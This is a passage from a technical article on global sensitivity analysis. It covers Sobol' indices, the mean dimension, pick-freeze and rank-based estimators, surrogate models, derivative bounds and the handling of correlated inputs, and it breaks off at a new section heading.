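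The sum of the total-order indices has a meaning of its own. Write |u| for the number of inputs in the set u. The mean dimension of a model is the average size of its terms, weighted by their shares of the variance:

mean dimension = the sum of |u| × S_u over every non-empty set u

The mean dimension equals the sum of the total-order indices S_Ti, because a term with |u| inputs contributes its share to |u| of them. Hoyt and Owen credit this identity to a 2006 paper by Liu and Owen. *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) describes the mean dimension as an expectation. The terms' variance shares are non-negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and draw a set of inputs at random. The mean dimension is the expected size of that set. For the Ishigami function, the set has one input with probability 0.756 and two with probability 0.244, so the mean dimension is 1.244.

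The mean dimension is 1 for an additive model and d for a product of d independent inputs with mean zero. Each interaction of 100 or more inputs raises the mean dimension above 1 by at least 99 times its share of the variance, so in a model with a mean dimension of 2, such interactions account for at most 1/99 of the variance.

An older measure, the effective dimension, is the smallest s for which terms with at most s inputs account for nearly all the variance, say 99 per cent. Owen finds the mean dimension much easier to estimate. It also separates models more finely, since two functions with an effective dimension of 2 could have mean dimensions of 1.03 and 1.05.

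### Partner, direction and shape

The gap for X_i does not identify the inputs that X_i interacts with. As the previous section showed, X1X2 + X3X4 and X1X3 + X2X4 have identical first-order and total-order indices. Analysts can find the interacting inputs from the second-order indices S_ij. In Saltelli and colleagues' model, the eight inputs form 28 pairs, and only the four pairs of a Z with its own weight have an index above zero. The largest is the fourth pair's, at 0.578, which equals the total-order index of the fourth weight. Sobol' gives an example where the inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements. If S_ij is much larger than S_i and S_j, compounds that contain both elements are probably important.

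The indices also do not give the direction or shape of an effect. Y = X and Y = −X both have an index of 1, because a function and its negative have the same variance. Y = X² also has an index of 1. The analyst can see both direction and shape by plotting the main effect f_i against X_i.

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, analyse a model with ten uncertain inputs that predicts the stress in a material under strain. Input 6 alone explains about 70 per cent of the variance, and inputs 3 and 7 explain about 10 and 5 per cent. The second-order indices show that input 6 interacts with input 3 (6 per cent) and with input 7 (3 per cent). The main-effects plot shows that raising input 6 lowers the stress nonlinearly. An engineer needs this plot to decide whether to raise or lower input 6, because the indices don't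 give the direction of its effect.

If an input's first-order index is zero, its main effect f_i is flat, so plotting it doesn't show how the input affects Y. In Saltelli and colleagues' scatterplot of Y against the fourth weight, for example, the mean of Y stays at zero while its spread grows with the weight. For such an input, the analyst can plot the pair term f_ij as a surface, or plot Y against X_i separately for low and high values of its partner. The input may not affect Y in a single direction, as with X3 in the Ishigami function.

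### When the rankings disagree

For the Ishigami function, X2 has the largest first-order index and X1 has the largest total-order index, so the most important input depends on which index is used. The table shows what each index means as a percentage of the variance of Y.

| Input | Average fall in variance if someone learns it | Average squared error if someone fixes it at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
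| X1 | 31% | 112% |
| X2 | 44% | 88% |
| X3 | 0% | 49% |

An analyst who can measure only one input should measure X2. If one input has to be held constant, X3 is the least bad choice, but the error is on average about half of the variance, even though X3 has no main effect. The error is 38 per cent of the variance if the constant is 0 and 244 per cent if it is π, the upper end of the range.

Saltelli and colleagues advise analysts to decide what they mean by "important" before computing anything, because otherwise they may get several rankings and have no way to choose between them. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend first-order indices for prioritising inputs and total-order indices for fixing them, as does *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020). Sobol' says that ranking inputs by their first-order indices is not enough when those indices sum to much less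 than 1.

Francom and Nachtsheim offer the total-order index as a single-number summary of an input's contribution. If only one number can be reported, it is probably the safer choice, because an input that matters only through interactions still gets a large value. But it is a poor guide to which input to measure. Although X1 has the largest total-order index in the Ishigami function, learning X1 removes 31 per cent of the variance on average, while learning X2 removes 44 per cent.

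## How are the indices computed, and how many model runs do they need?

The Ishigami function's indices can be computed from a few integrals, but most models are programs with no formula to integrate. Analysts estimate these models' indices by running the models on random inputs. The standard method, pick-freeze, estimates the first-order and total-order index of every input using N(d + 2) runs for a model with d inputs. With 10 inputs and N = 1,000, that is 12,000 runs. These take seconds for a small neural network, but more than a year on one machine for a simulation that takes an hour per run. Most of the other methods below are designed to reduce the number of runs.

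The most direct way to estimate S_i follows its definition. The analyst fixes X_i at some value, runs the model m times with the other inputs random, and averages the outputs. The variance of these means across many values of X_i estimates Var(E[Y | X_i]). Zhang and Chen (2026) analyse this approach, which they call nested simulation, in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*. Because each mean still contains noise, the variance estimate is too high by (Var(Y) − Var(E[Y | X_i]))/m on average. For example, an input with no effect gets an estimated index of about 0.1 if m is 10. To reduce the error, the analyst therefore has to increase both m and the number of values of X_i. Cutting the typical error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many runs with nested simulation, but about 100 times with pick-freeze.

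### Pairs of runs

Pick-freeze uses pairs of runs instead of means. Suppose we draw all the inputs at random and run the model to get Y. We then keep X_i, redraw every other input independently, and run the model again to get Y′. Once X_i is known, Y and Y′ are independent and have the same mean, E[Y | X_i]. The mean of their product, given X_i, is therefore the square of that conditional mean. Averaging over X_i gives E[YY′] = E[(E[Y | X_i])²], and subtracting the squared overall mean from both sides gives

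Cov(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | X_i])

The covariance between the outputs of two runs that share only X_i is the numerator of the first-order index. If the runs share a group of inputs instead, the covariance is the numerator of that group's closed index.

For the total-order index, we do the opposite: we redraw only X_i and keep the other inputs, which gives an output Y″. The section on fixing an input derived the identity for this pair:

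E[(Y − Y″)²] / 2 = E[Var(Y | X_~i)]

This is the numerator of S_Ti. Neither identity requires the model to be continuous, but both require independent inputs. With correlated inputs, the redrawn values would have to come from their conditional distribution given the fixed inputs.

### The algorithm

Estimating each index from its own pairs would take two runs per pair and 2d sets of pairs. The standard algorithm reuses runs:

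1. Draw two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and d columns. Each row is a complete set of inputs.
2. For each input i, make a mixed table A_B^(i) by copying A and replacing its column i with column i of B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the d mixed tables. This takes N(d + 2) runs.

Corresponding rows of A and A_B^(i) differ only in X_i, so they are used to estimate the total-order index. Corresponding rows of B and A_B^(i) share only X_i, so they are used to estimate the first-order index. Each model run on a row of A_B^(i) therefore contributes to both indices.

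The formulas that Jansen proposed use squared differences for both indices. Write f(A)_v for the output from row v of A, and V for the variance of the outputs:

S_Ti ≈ (1/2N) × the sum over v of (f(A)_v − f(A_B^(i))_v)² / V

S_i ≈ 1 − (1/2N) × the sum over v of (f(B)_v − f(A_B^(i))_v)² / V

The second formula works because half the mean squared difference between Y and Y′ is Var(Y) − Cov(Y, Y′), the part of the variance that X_i does not explain.

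An analyst who needs only total-order indices can skip the runs on B, which reduces the number of runs to N(d + 1). Swapping several columns at once also saves runs and gives indices for groups of inputs. The digit-recognising network that Hoyt and Owen studied takes 784 pixels as input, so computing both first-order and total-order indices with N = 1,000 needs 786,000 runs. Grouping the pixels into 49 patches of 16 reduces this to 51,000.

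### A calculation with four rows

In the example of the commuter who can miss a connection, the train is input 1 and the crossing is input 2. Suppose the random draws for N = 4 are as follows.

| Row | A | B | f(A) | f(B) | f(A_B^(1)) | f(A_B^(2)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | late, open | on time, closed | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | on time, closed | on time, open | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
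| 3 | on time, open | late, closed | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | late, closed | late, open | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

In row 1, A_B^(1) takes the train from B and the crossing from A, so the train is on time, the crossing is open, and the delay is 0. Every column of outputs happens to contain each possible delay once, so V is exactly 14, and any error in the results comes from the pairing.

For the train's total-order index, the differences f(A) − f(A_B^(1)) are 4, 0, −4 and 0. Their squares add up to 32. Dividing by 2N = 8 gives 4, and dividing by 14 gives 0.29. The other three estimates work the same way.

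| Index | Sum of squared differences | Estimate | Exact value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train, total-order | 32 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Crossing, total-order | 80 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Train, first-order | 80 | 1 − 10/14 = 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Crossing, first-order | 128 | 1 − 16/14 = −0.14 | 0.29 |

All four estimates are wrong, and the total-order indices rank the two inputs in the wrong order. The crossing's state differs between A and B in all four rows, although on average it would differ in two. The train's state differs in only two rows, and in both the crossing is open in A, which is when a late train matters least.

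A 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.01 for the train's total-order index takes about 34,000 rows, or about 135,000 runs for a model with two inputs. For the train, half the squared difference in a row is 0 with probability one half, and 8 or 32 with probability one quarter each. Its mean is 10, as it should be, and its standard deviation is 13.1. If we treat V as known, the standard error of the index with N rows is therefore 13.1/(14√N), or 0.94/√N, which is 0.47 for 4 rows and 0.03 for 1,000.

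### Estimates below 0 and above 1

The exact indices lie between 0 and 1, but their estimates can fall outside that range. Jansen's first-order formula subtracts a random quantity from 1. For the crossing, that quantity was 16/14, so the estimate was −1/7. Jansen's total-order formula can't go below 0, because it adds up squares, but it can exceed 1. In the staircase light example, both total-order indices are exactly 1, so about half the estimates will be above 1.

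A slightly negative estimate usually means that the index is close to zero. A large negative one suggests that N is too small or that the formula is poor. The total-order formula that Saltelli and colleagues published in their textbook can be a poor choice. It also uses pairs that differ only in X_i, but it multiplies the two outputs and subtracts the squared mean, which it estimates from different rows. If the output is the commuter's whole journey, with a fixed 100 minutes of travel plus the delay, the variance and all the indices are the same as before. But the formula now subtracts one number near 10,800 from another to find a variance of at most 14. With 1,000 rows, the standard error of the train's total-order index is about 1.7, compared with 0.03 for Jansen's formula, where the 100 minutes cancel in every difference.

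*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared eight formulas for estimating total-order indices. Earlier comparisons had mostly used one or two test functions, so the formulas that did best might not have done so under other conditions. Puy and colleagues ran 18,432 simulations under randomly varied conditions. In each one they built a new function of 3 to 100 inputs by combining ten basic shapes, such as linear, periodic and discontinuous ones, with random weights and interactions. They also varied the input distributions, the sampling method and the total number of model runs, from 10 to 1,000.

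In one comparison of formulas for estimating the indices, the median correlation between the estimated and true ranks of the inputs was about 0.9 for the formulas of Jansen, Janon and Monod, Azzini and Rosati, and Razavi and Gupta. It was only about 0.35 for those of Homma and Saltelli, Saltelli and colleagues, and Glen and Isaacs, and about 0.2 for a formula adapted from Owen. In some simulations the weaker formulas reversed the true ranking, and many of their estimates were then below 0 or above 1. The formulas of Jansen and of Janon and Monod ranked the inputs well with 2 to 20 runs per input, and almost perfectly once there were 40 to 60.

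The functions had no exact solutions, so the "true" indices were Jansen estimates from 2,048 rows. These reference values contain some error, but they probably didn't favour Jansen's formula much, because its numerator is correct on average. Jansen's formula and Janon and Monod's gave similar results, as expected, since their numerators are algebraically equal. The two formulas differ only in which runs they use to estimate V.

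Razavi and Gupta's formula ranked inputs very well, but its index values were sometimes wrong by more than 100. Jansen's formula, Janon and Monod's, and Azzini and Rosati's are better choices for an analyst who needs accurate values as well as the ranking.

### Small first-order indices

Small first-order indices are harder to estimate. If X_i has no effect, Y and Y′ are independent, and the estimated index has a standard error of about 1/√N. With 1,000 rows that is 0.03, too large to distinguish an index of 0.01 from 0. Replacing the outputs being multiplied with differences that X_i alone causes can reduce the error. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) does this for one of the two factors. A formula by Owen does it for both, so the error shrinks along with the effect, and an input with no effect gets an estimate of exactly 0. Owen's formula needs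 four runs for each row.

Zhang and Chen tested these formulas on the Ishigami function, on product functions like Sobol's, and on a five-input model of rainfall and river flow. Owen's formula was the most accurate for indices below about 0.1, and ordinary pick-freeze was best above about 0.4. They recommend a new estimator, the split jackknife, for analysts who don't know in advance how large the index will be. It starts from nested simulation, recomputes the estimate with some of the runs left out, and uses the change in the estimate to remove the bias. It also estimates the overall mean from separate runs. It was accurate for both large and small indices, and its error shrank as fast as pick-freeze's as the number of runs grew.

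Another method estimates all the variance shares together and keeps them from going negative. Ordinary pick-freeze needs about 2^d × N runs to estimate all the shares, and some of its estimates can be negative. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, start with positive guesses that add up to 1. At each step, their algorithm picks a random set of inputs and runs the model on two input points that have the same values for that set. It then multiplies each share by a correction and rescales the shares to add up to 1 again. It doesn't store past runs, so it can handle data that arrive continuously. On two test functions, its estimates varied less than those of ordinary pick-freeze for a similar number of runs. But it still tracks 2^d shares, so it suits models with few inputs.

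### Better points and confidence intervals

Quasi-random points, such as those of a Sobol' sequence, fill the input space more evenly than random points, which leave gaps and clusters. For a smooth model, the estimation error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/N with quasi-random points, compared with 1/√N with random points. The analyst generates a sequence with 2d columns and uses the first d for A and the rest for B. Generating A and B separately from the same sequence would make them identical, so every difference between their model outputs would be zero.

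In Puy and colleagues' simulations, every formula except Razavi and Gupta's estimated the index values more accurately with quasi-random points than with plain random ones. Puy and colleagues also cite evidence that plain random points can be better when high-order interactions matter.

Latin hypercube sampling also spreads points evenly, by cutting the range of each input into N equally likely strips and putting one point in each. Earlier work found that it lowers the variance of pick-freeze, but Zhang and Chen show that it doesn't make the error shrink at a faster rate. With it, plain nested simulation became the most reliable of their estimators for first-order indices. But it makes the split jackknife fail, because the points are no longer independent and so the bias no longer cancels. With a fixed number of runs per value, the error then stops shrinking even as the analyst adds more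 runs.

An estimate without a confidence interval is hard to use, since 0.05 ± 0.01 and 0.05 ± 0.2 can lead to different decisions. With random points, pick-freeze estimates are approximately normal for large N, and there are formulas for their standard errors. Many analysts instead use the bootstrap, which needs no new model runs. They draw N rows at random from the existing N, with repeats allowed, recompute the indices, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the estimates vary. Each row's outputs from A, B and all the mixed tables must stay together, because the estimates depend on how these outputs are paired.

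These methods assume that the rows are independent, but the rows of a quasi-random sequence are not. The usual solution is to randomise the whole sequence several times, compute the indices for each version, and use the spread between the results to estimate the error.

### Using runs that already exist

Pick-freeze needs runs at specially chosen inputs, but an analyst may have only a few hundred old runs at random inputs and no way to make more. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis*, show how to estimate every first-order index from such a sample by adapting a correlation coefficient that the statistician Sourav Chatterjee introduced.

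First, sort the n runs by X_i. Two neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same X_i, while their other inputs are unrelated. They are therefore almost a pick-freeze pair that shares only X_i. Write Y_(j) for the output of the run with the j-th smallest X_i, and Ȳ for the mean output:

S_i ≈ [(1/n) × the sum over j of Y_(j) Y_(j+1) − Ȳ²] / [(1/n) × the sum over j of Y_j² − Ȳ²]

The last run in the list is paired with the first. For each other input, the analyst sorts the same runs by that input, so n runs are enough for all d first-order indices.

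Gamboa and colleagues compared the two methods on a product of six factors, repeating each estimate 500 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimates for the first input, whose exact index is 0.46.

| Total runs | Pick-freeze | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 350 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 700 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Ranking with 70 runs is about as accurate as pick-freeze with 700. Pick-freeze divides its 700 runs among seven tables, so each index depends on only 100 pairs, while ranking uses all 700 runs for every index. The advantage grows with the number of inputs. Neither method can measure the sixth input's index, which is exactly 0.04, because even with 700 runs the typical error of ranking is also about 0.04.

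Gamboa and colleagues first posted the method in March 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. A version posted in May 2026 corrects two errors in the formula for the estimator's variance. The correction doesn't affect the table, which shows measured errors, but confidence intervals computed with the original formula need to be recomputed. *Efficiency of the averaged rank-based estimator for first order Sobol index inference* (Klein and Rochet, 2023) improves the method by also pairing runs that are two, three or more places apart in the sorted list. Averaging these estimates gives the lowest variance theoretically possible for large samples.

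Ranking doesn't directly give total-order indices. S_Ti is 1 minus the closed index of all the other inputs, so estimating it this way would require pairs of runs that nearly agree on d − 1 inputs at once. Sorting works for one input, but points in nine dimensions have no natural order, and even the nearest neighbours are far apart. With 1,000 uniform points in nine dimensions, a cube has to span almost half the range of every input to contain one point on average. Such neighbours differ in the other inputs as well as in X_i, so an estimate based on them would attribute some of the other inputs' effects to X_i.

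With few inputs, nearest neighbours can still work. *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening* (2026) uses them to estimate a pair's interaction from a single sample, and the estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows. Costa and colleagues note that the best guarantees for one such method cover groups of at most three inputs. Guarantees for newer methods, which use weighted local averages, cover groups of any size, but only for smooth models. In Costa and colleagues' test on a function with a jump, these newer methods got the indices wrong, while pick-freeze gave good results.

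### Surrogates

When each run takes a lot of computing time, analysts often fit a fast approximation, or surrogate, to a few hundred or a few thousand runs and compute the surrogate's indices instead. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps: choose input points that cover the space, run the simulation there, fit the surrogate, and test its predictions on runs left out of the fit. If the predictions are poor, the analyst adds runs or tries another type of surrogate.

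Polynomial chaos is a type of surrogate whose indices need no sampling at all. It approximates the output by a weighted sum of polynomials:

Y ≈ a_0 + a_1 Ψ_1 + a_2 Ψ_2 + …

The polynomials Ψ_j are chosen to suit the input distribution, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. The variance of the sum is therefore the sum of the squared weights. Each polynomial involves a particular set of inputs, so each squared weight belongs to one ANOVA term:

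S_i = (the sum of a_j² over polynomials that involve only X_i) / (the sum of a_j² over all j ≥ 1)

S_Ti = (the sum of a_j² over polynomials that involve X_i) / (the sum of a_j² over all j ≥ 1)

For example, let Y = 2X1 + X2 + 3X1X2, with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. Each input has variance 1/3, so the suitable polynomials are √3 X1, √3 X2 and 3X1X2, and their weights are 2/√3, 1/√3 and 1. The squared weights are 4/3, 1/3 and 1, which add up to 8/3. The first-order indices of X1 and X2 are therefore 0.5 and 0.125, and their total-order indices are 0.875 and 0.5.

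The number of polynomials up to degree 3 grows from 286 for 10 inputs to 176,851 for 100. An ordinary least-squares fit needs at least as many runs as weights, so with many inputs the analyst has to assume that most weights are zero.

Gaussian processes, another common choice, predict the output at a new point from the outputs at nearby points and give a variance for each prediction, which is larger far from the existing runs. There is usually no simple formula for their indices, so *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies the algorithm with A, B and the mixed tables to the surrogate, with N up to a few thousand. This is feasible because each surrogate run takes little computation. Fitting can become slow, since the computation for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of training runs.

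Corona Guevara and Hu (2026), in *Structured Neural Chaos*, replace the fixed polynomials with small neural networks to compute indices at every place and time in a simulation's output, such as every point along a beam. Their method builds the main effects and then the pair interactions one piece at a time, fitting each new piece to what the earlier ones left unexplained, and drops a piece if it barely reduces the error. The pieces are uncorrelated, so the squared weights give the indices, as in polynomial chaos. On five test problems with 2 to 13 inputs, the method used 512 to 8,192 simulation runs, and training took between one minute and almost three hours. With 13 inputs, 8,192 runs are enough for only 546 rows in pick-freeze. But the method leaves out interactions of three or more inputs, so its total-order indices don't include them.

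### How wrong can a surrogate's indices be?

Indices computed from a surrogate miss any effect that the surrogate misses, and running the surrogate more times won't reveal the error. For the commuter with the missed connection, the best surrogate without interactions explains 13/14 of the variance, or 93 per cent, which looks like a good fit. But its total-order indices equal its first-order indices, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the two delays don't interact.

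We can work out how large the error might be. Suppose the surrogate's mean squared error is a share ε of the variance of Y. The main effect of X_i in the model is its main effect in the surrogate plus its main effect in the error. Averaging can't increase a variance, so the last of these has a variance of at most ε Var(Y). The standard deviations of the two main effects therefore differ by at most √ε times the standard deviation of Y. In terms of indices, with both numerators divided by the model's variance:

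|√S_i(model) − √S_i(surrogate)| ≤ √ε

The same holds for total-order indices. If a surrogate explains 99 per cent of the variance, √ε is 0.1. When the surrogate's index is 0.25, the model's index is then between 0.16 and 0.36, and an input that the surrogate leaves out could have an index of up to 0.01. At 99.9 per cent, the range around 0.25 narrows to between 0.22 and 0.28. These are worst cases, in which the whole error involves one input, and the typical error is probably much smaller. Even so, a surrogate with an ε of 0.01 is not accurate enough to justify reporting indices to three decimal places.

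Collins and colleagues favour Bayesian surrogates, which give a range of plausible functions instead of a single best fit. The analyst can compute the indices for many of these functions and report how much the indices vary. Collins and colleagues leave neural networks out of their review because they consider the networks' uncertainty estimates less reliable than those of Gaussian processes. A surrogate's uncertainty estimate may also be too small if the model has a jump that the surrogate smooths over, so the most important indices are still worth checking with a few pairs of runs of the original model.

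### A bound from derivatives

For a trained neural network, individual runs are cheap, but there may be thousands of inputs. Derivatives help here. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the derivative of the output with respect to every input at once, for roughly the cost of a few runs, however many inputs there are. Averaging the squared derivatives over random inputs gives an upper bound on each total-order index. If X_i is uniform on [0, 1], then

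S_Ti ≤ E[(∂f/∂X_i)²] / (π² Var(Y))

The bound comes from fixing all the other inputs, so that the output is a function g of X_i alone. This function can be written as a constant plus a sum of cosine waves, where wave k is c_k √2 cos(kπX_i). The variance of g is the sum of the c_k². Differentiating wave k multiplies its amplitude by kπ, so the mean squared derivative is the sum of k²π² c_k². This is at least π² times the variance, because k is at least 1. Averaging over the other inputs gives the bound. If the range of X_i has width w, the bound is w² times as large. If X_i is normal with variance σ², σ² replaces 1/π².

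If the mean squared derivative for an input on [0, 1] is 1 per cent of the variance of Y, the input's total-order index is at most about 0.001, and an analyst can safely fix that input. For the network with 784 pixels, 1,000 random images are enough to estimate all 784 bounds, which takes a few thousand runs instead of 786,000.

The bound is much less useful for ranking the inputs that matter. For a linear function of uniform inputs, it is only 22 per cent too high. For the Ishigami function it is far too high:

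| Input | Exact total-order index | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| X2 | 0.44 | 7.08 |
| X3 | 0.24 | 3.17 |

All three bounds are above 1, so they add no information, because an index can't exceed 1. X1 has the largest index but the smallest bound. Rapid waves have steep slopes, which raise the mean squared derivative without raising the variance. X2 has the largest bound because sin² X2 rises and falls twice over its range.

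The bound also requires the output to change continuously with X_i. A network's score usually does, but its final decision, such as "cat" or "not cat", is a step. The derivative of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the formula would give a bound of 0 for an input that could change the decision. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs that are either on or off, such as the masks that hide parts of an image to explain a single prediction, but pick-freeze still works for them.

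## What do the indices mean when inputs are correlated?

When inputs are correlated, learning the value of one also reveals something about the others. First-order and total-order indices still have a meaning, but they no longer divide the output variance into shares. The first-order indices of two inputs can add up to almost 2, and an input that the model never uses can have a large first-order index.

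### What stops working

Let Y = X1 + X2, where both inputs are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and have correlation r. The variance of Y is 2 + 2r. The mean of X2 given X1 is rX1, so E[Y | X1] = (1 + r)X1, which has variance (1 + r)². If X2 is known instead, the remaining variance of Y is that of X1 given X2, which is 1 − r². Dividing both by 2 + 2r gives

S_1 = (1 + r)/2 and S_T1 = (1 − r)/2

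and the same values for X2.

| Correlation r | S_i | S_Ti | Sum of the S_i | Sum of the S_Ti |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Here S_i is larger than S_Ti whenever r is positive, which can't happen with independent inputs. At r = −0.9, S_Ti exceeds S_i by 0.9, even though the model is a sum with no interactions.

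The cause is that the terms are no longer orthogonal, as in the earlier case of two inputs that are always equal. For a correlation of r, the recursion gives f_1 = (1 + r)X1, f_2 = (1 + r)X2 and f_12 = −r(X1 + X2). Each main effect contains part of the other input's effect, and f_12 subtracts what the main effects count twice. The variances of the three terms add up to (1 + r + r²) times the variance of Y, or 2.71 times at r = 0.9.

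A product has a similar problem. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) derive the indices of Y = X1X2 for normal inputs with mean zero and correlation r. Each input has a first-order index of 2r²/(1 + r²) and a total-order index of (1 − r²)/(1 + r²). When r = 0, these are 0 and 1, as expected for a pure interaction. When r = 0.9, they are 0.90 and 0.10, almost the same as for the sum.

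### What 0.95 and 0.05 still mean

The variance of Y splits into an explained and a remaining part whether or not the inputs are correlated. S_i is therefore still the percentage of variance that someone can expect to remove by learning X_i, and it remains a sound guide to which single input to measure. At r = 0.9, learning X1 removes 95 per cent of the variance of Y on average, because it also reveals most of X2. If X2 is already known, learning X1 removes only the remaining 5 per cent. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a Sobol' index of dependent inputs is no longer the percentage of variance that those inputs explain. That is right for the shares of separate terms, but not for S_i.

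When inputs are correlated, Sobol' indices are a poor guide to which inputs the function uses. If Y = X1 and X2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1, then S_2 is 0.81, even though X2 is not in the formula. The total-order index of X2 is correctly 0, but that of X1 is only 0.19, although X1 is the only input in the formula. If the two inputs were always equal, both total-order indices would be 0. A total-order index of 0 therefore means that the other inputs determine the output, but the function may still use this one.

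This matters for fixing inputs. The 0.05 is still the error, as a share of the variance, of the best approximation to Y that uses X2 alone, and *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* relies on total-order indices because this reading survives dependence. But the best approximation is now 1.9X2, in which X2 stands in for the missing input. An analyst who keeps the original model and sets X1 to its mean gets X2, with an error of 1/3.8, or 26 per cent. Setting X1 to a random value gives 53 per cent on average, not the 10 per cent that the formula 2 S_Ti would predict. **With correlated inputs, a small total-order index justifies refitting a model without the input, but not holding the input constant in the existing model.**

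Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque give an example that seems to count against using first-order indices to set priorities. Y is the sum of three normal inputs, X1, X2 and X3, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. X1 has a correlation of 0.75 with each of the others, which have a correlation of 0.15 with each other. X1 has the highest first-order index of the three, 0.95, but its total-order index is 0.0004. They then cut each standard deviation by 20 per cent in turn, keeping the correlations fixed. The variance of Y fell from 2.06 to 1.95 when they cut X1's standard deviation, and to 1.60 when they cut X3's. They conclude that the first-order indices give the wrong priority.

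I don't think their test settles the question, because learning an input's value is different from shrinking its spread. Learning X1 also reduces the uncertainty about X2 and X3, and lowers the variance of Y to 0.10, whereas shrinking the spread of X1 leaves X2 and X3 as uncertain as before.

### Redrawing an input alone, or given the others

When inputs are correlated, an analyst using pick-freeze must choose how to redraw them. Marginal resampling draws a new X_i from its own distribution, regardless of the other inputs' values. Conditional resampling draws X_i from its distribution given those values. The two methods are the same when inputs are independent. When inputs are correlated, only conditional resampling gives the S_i and S_Ti defined by conditional variances.

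An analyst can resample from the marginals by accident, by filling the tables A and B with correlated rows and then swapping columns as usual. For the sum with r = 0.9, Jansen's formulas then converge to a first-order index of 0.74 and a total-order index of 0.26. The covariance formula for the first-order index, which agrees with Jansen's when inputs are independent, converges to 0.5. The true first-order and total-order indices are 0.95 and 0.05, and nothing in the output reveals the error.

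Marginal resampling also creates unrealistic inputs. At r = 0.9, X1 and X2 differ by more than 1.34 in about 3 out of 1,000 real cases, but in about a third of cases after an independent redraw. In housing data, a redraw may produce a house with six bedrooms and 25 square metres of floor. A simulation may crash on such an input, and a trained model will return a prediction that its training data did not constrain. The analyst then divides up variance that comes partly from cases that never happen.

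Conditional resampling avoids input combinations that never occur, and it is suited to questions about information, such as what a new measurement would add to those already made. But suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, and that one model returns X1 and another returns X2. Every conditional index is the same for both models, because they agree on every input that occurs. Marginal resampling distinguishes them because it includes inputs where X1 and X2 differ. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the sensor for X1 fails needs those inputs, because a failed sensor can make X1 and X2 differ.

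The same choice comes up when auditing a lending model that uses postcodes but not ethnicity. If the two are correlated, ethnicity has a first-order index above zero whenever the average score differs between ethnic groups. An auditor can use this index to check whether scores differ between groups, but needs the marginal version, which is zero here, to check whether the formula contains ethnicity.

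Cost also differs. Marginal resampling only needs shuffled columns, while conditional resampling needs the distribution of each input given all the others, which is hard to estimate from data when there are many inputs. (Retraining a model without the input is a way round this for the total-order index.)

### A decomposition that allows correlation

A third option is to change the decomposition so that the terms describe the function, but their variances and covariances come from the real, correlated inputs. Charles Stone (1994) and Giles Hooker (2007) worked out the main idea, a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality. It only requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own inputs. For example, the interaction f_12 must be uncorrelated with any function of X1 alone or of X2 alone, but f_1 and f_2 may be correlated with each other. For the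 sum of two normals, this gives f_1 = X1, f_2 = X2 and no interaction, whatever r is.

Such a decomposition exists and is unique only if the inputs are not too dependent. Chastaing and colleagues require that, for every split of the inputs into two groups, the joint density be at least M times the density the inputs would have if the two groups were independent, for some constant M > 0. For two inputs, they show that this means the joint distribution is a mixture in which the inputs are drawn independently with probability M. The condition therefore fails if some values of the inputs can occur separately but not together. It also fails for correlated normal inputs. For two standard normal inputs with r = 0.9, the point (2, −2) is less than 10⁻¹⁵ times as likely as under independence, and the ratio approaches zero further out in that direction.

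*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) replaces this with two weaker conditions. First, no group of inputs may be an exact function of another group, unless one contains the other. Second, the dependence must not be too strong. This means that a matrix built from the largest correlations between functions of one group and functions of another, after removing what the groups share, must be positive definite. For two normal inputs, these conditions only require r to be strictly between −1 and 1, so the example above meets them.

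Their construction uses oblique projections. The conditional mean E[Y | X1] is an orthogonal projection, the function of X1 closest to Y, so it includes whatever X1 predicts about the effects of other inputs. An oblique projection onto the same functions treats the other terms as separate directions and leaves them out. In the sum, the orthogonal projection gives (1 + r)X1 and the oblique one gives X1.

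The index of a term is its covariance with the output, divided by the variance of the output:

index of u = Cov(f_u, Y) / Var(Y) = [Var(f_u) + the sum of Cov(f_u, f_v) over the other terms v] / Var(Y)

The terms add up to Y, apart from the constant, so the indices always add up to 1. Il Idrissi and colleagues call the variance part the structural contribution and the covariance part the correlative contribution. In the sum with r = 0.9, each input has a structural part of 0.26 and a correlative part of 0.24, so its index is 0.5. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes covariance indices as the best existing alternative when inputs are correlated.

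### Two yes-or-no inputs

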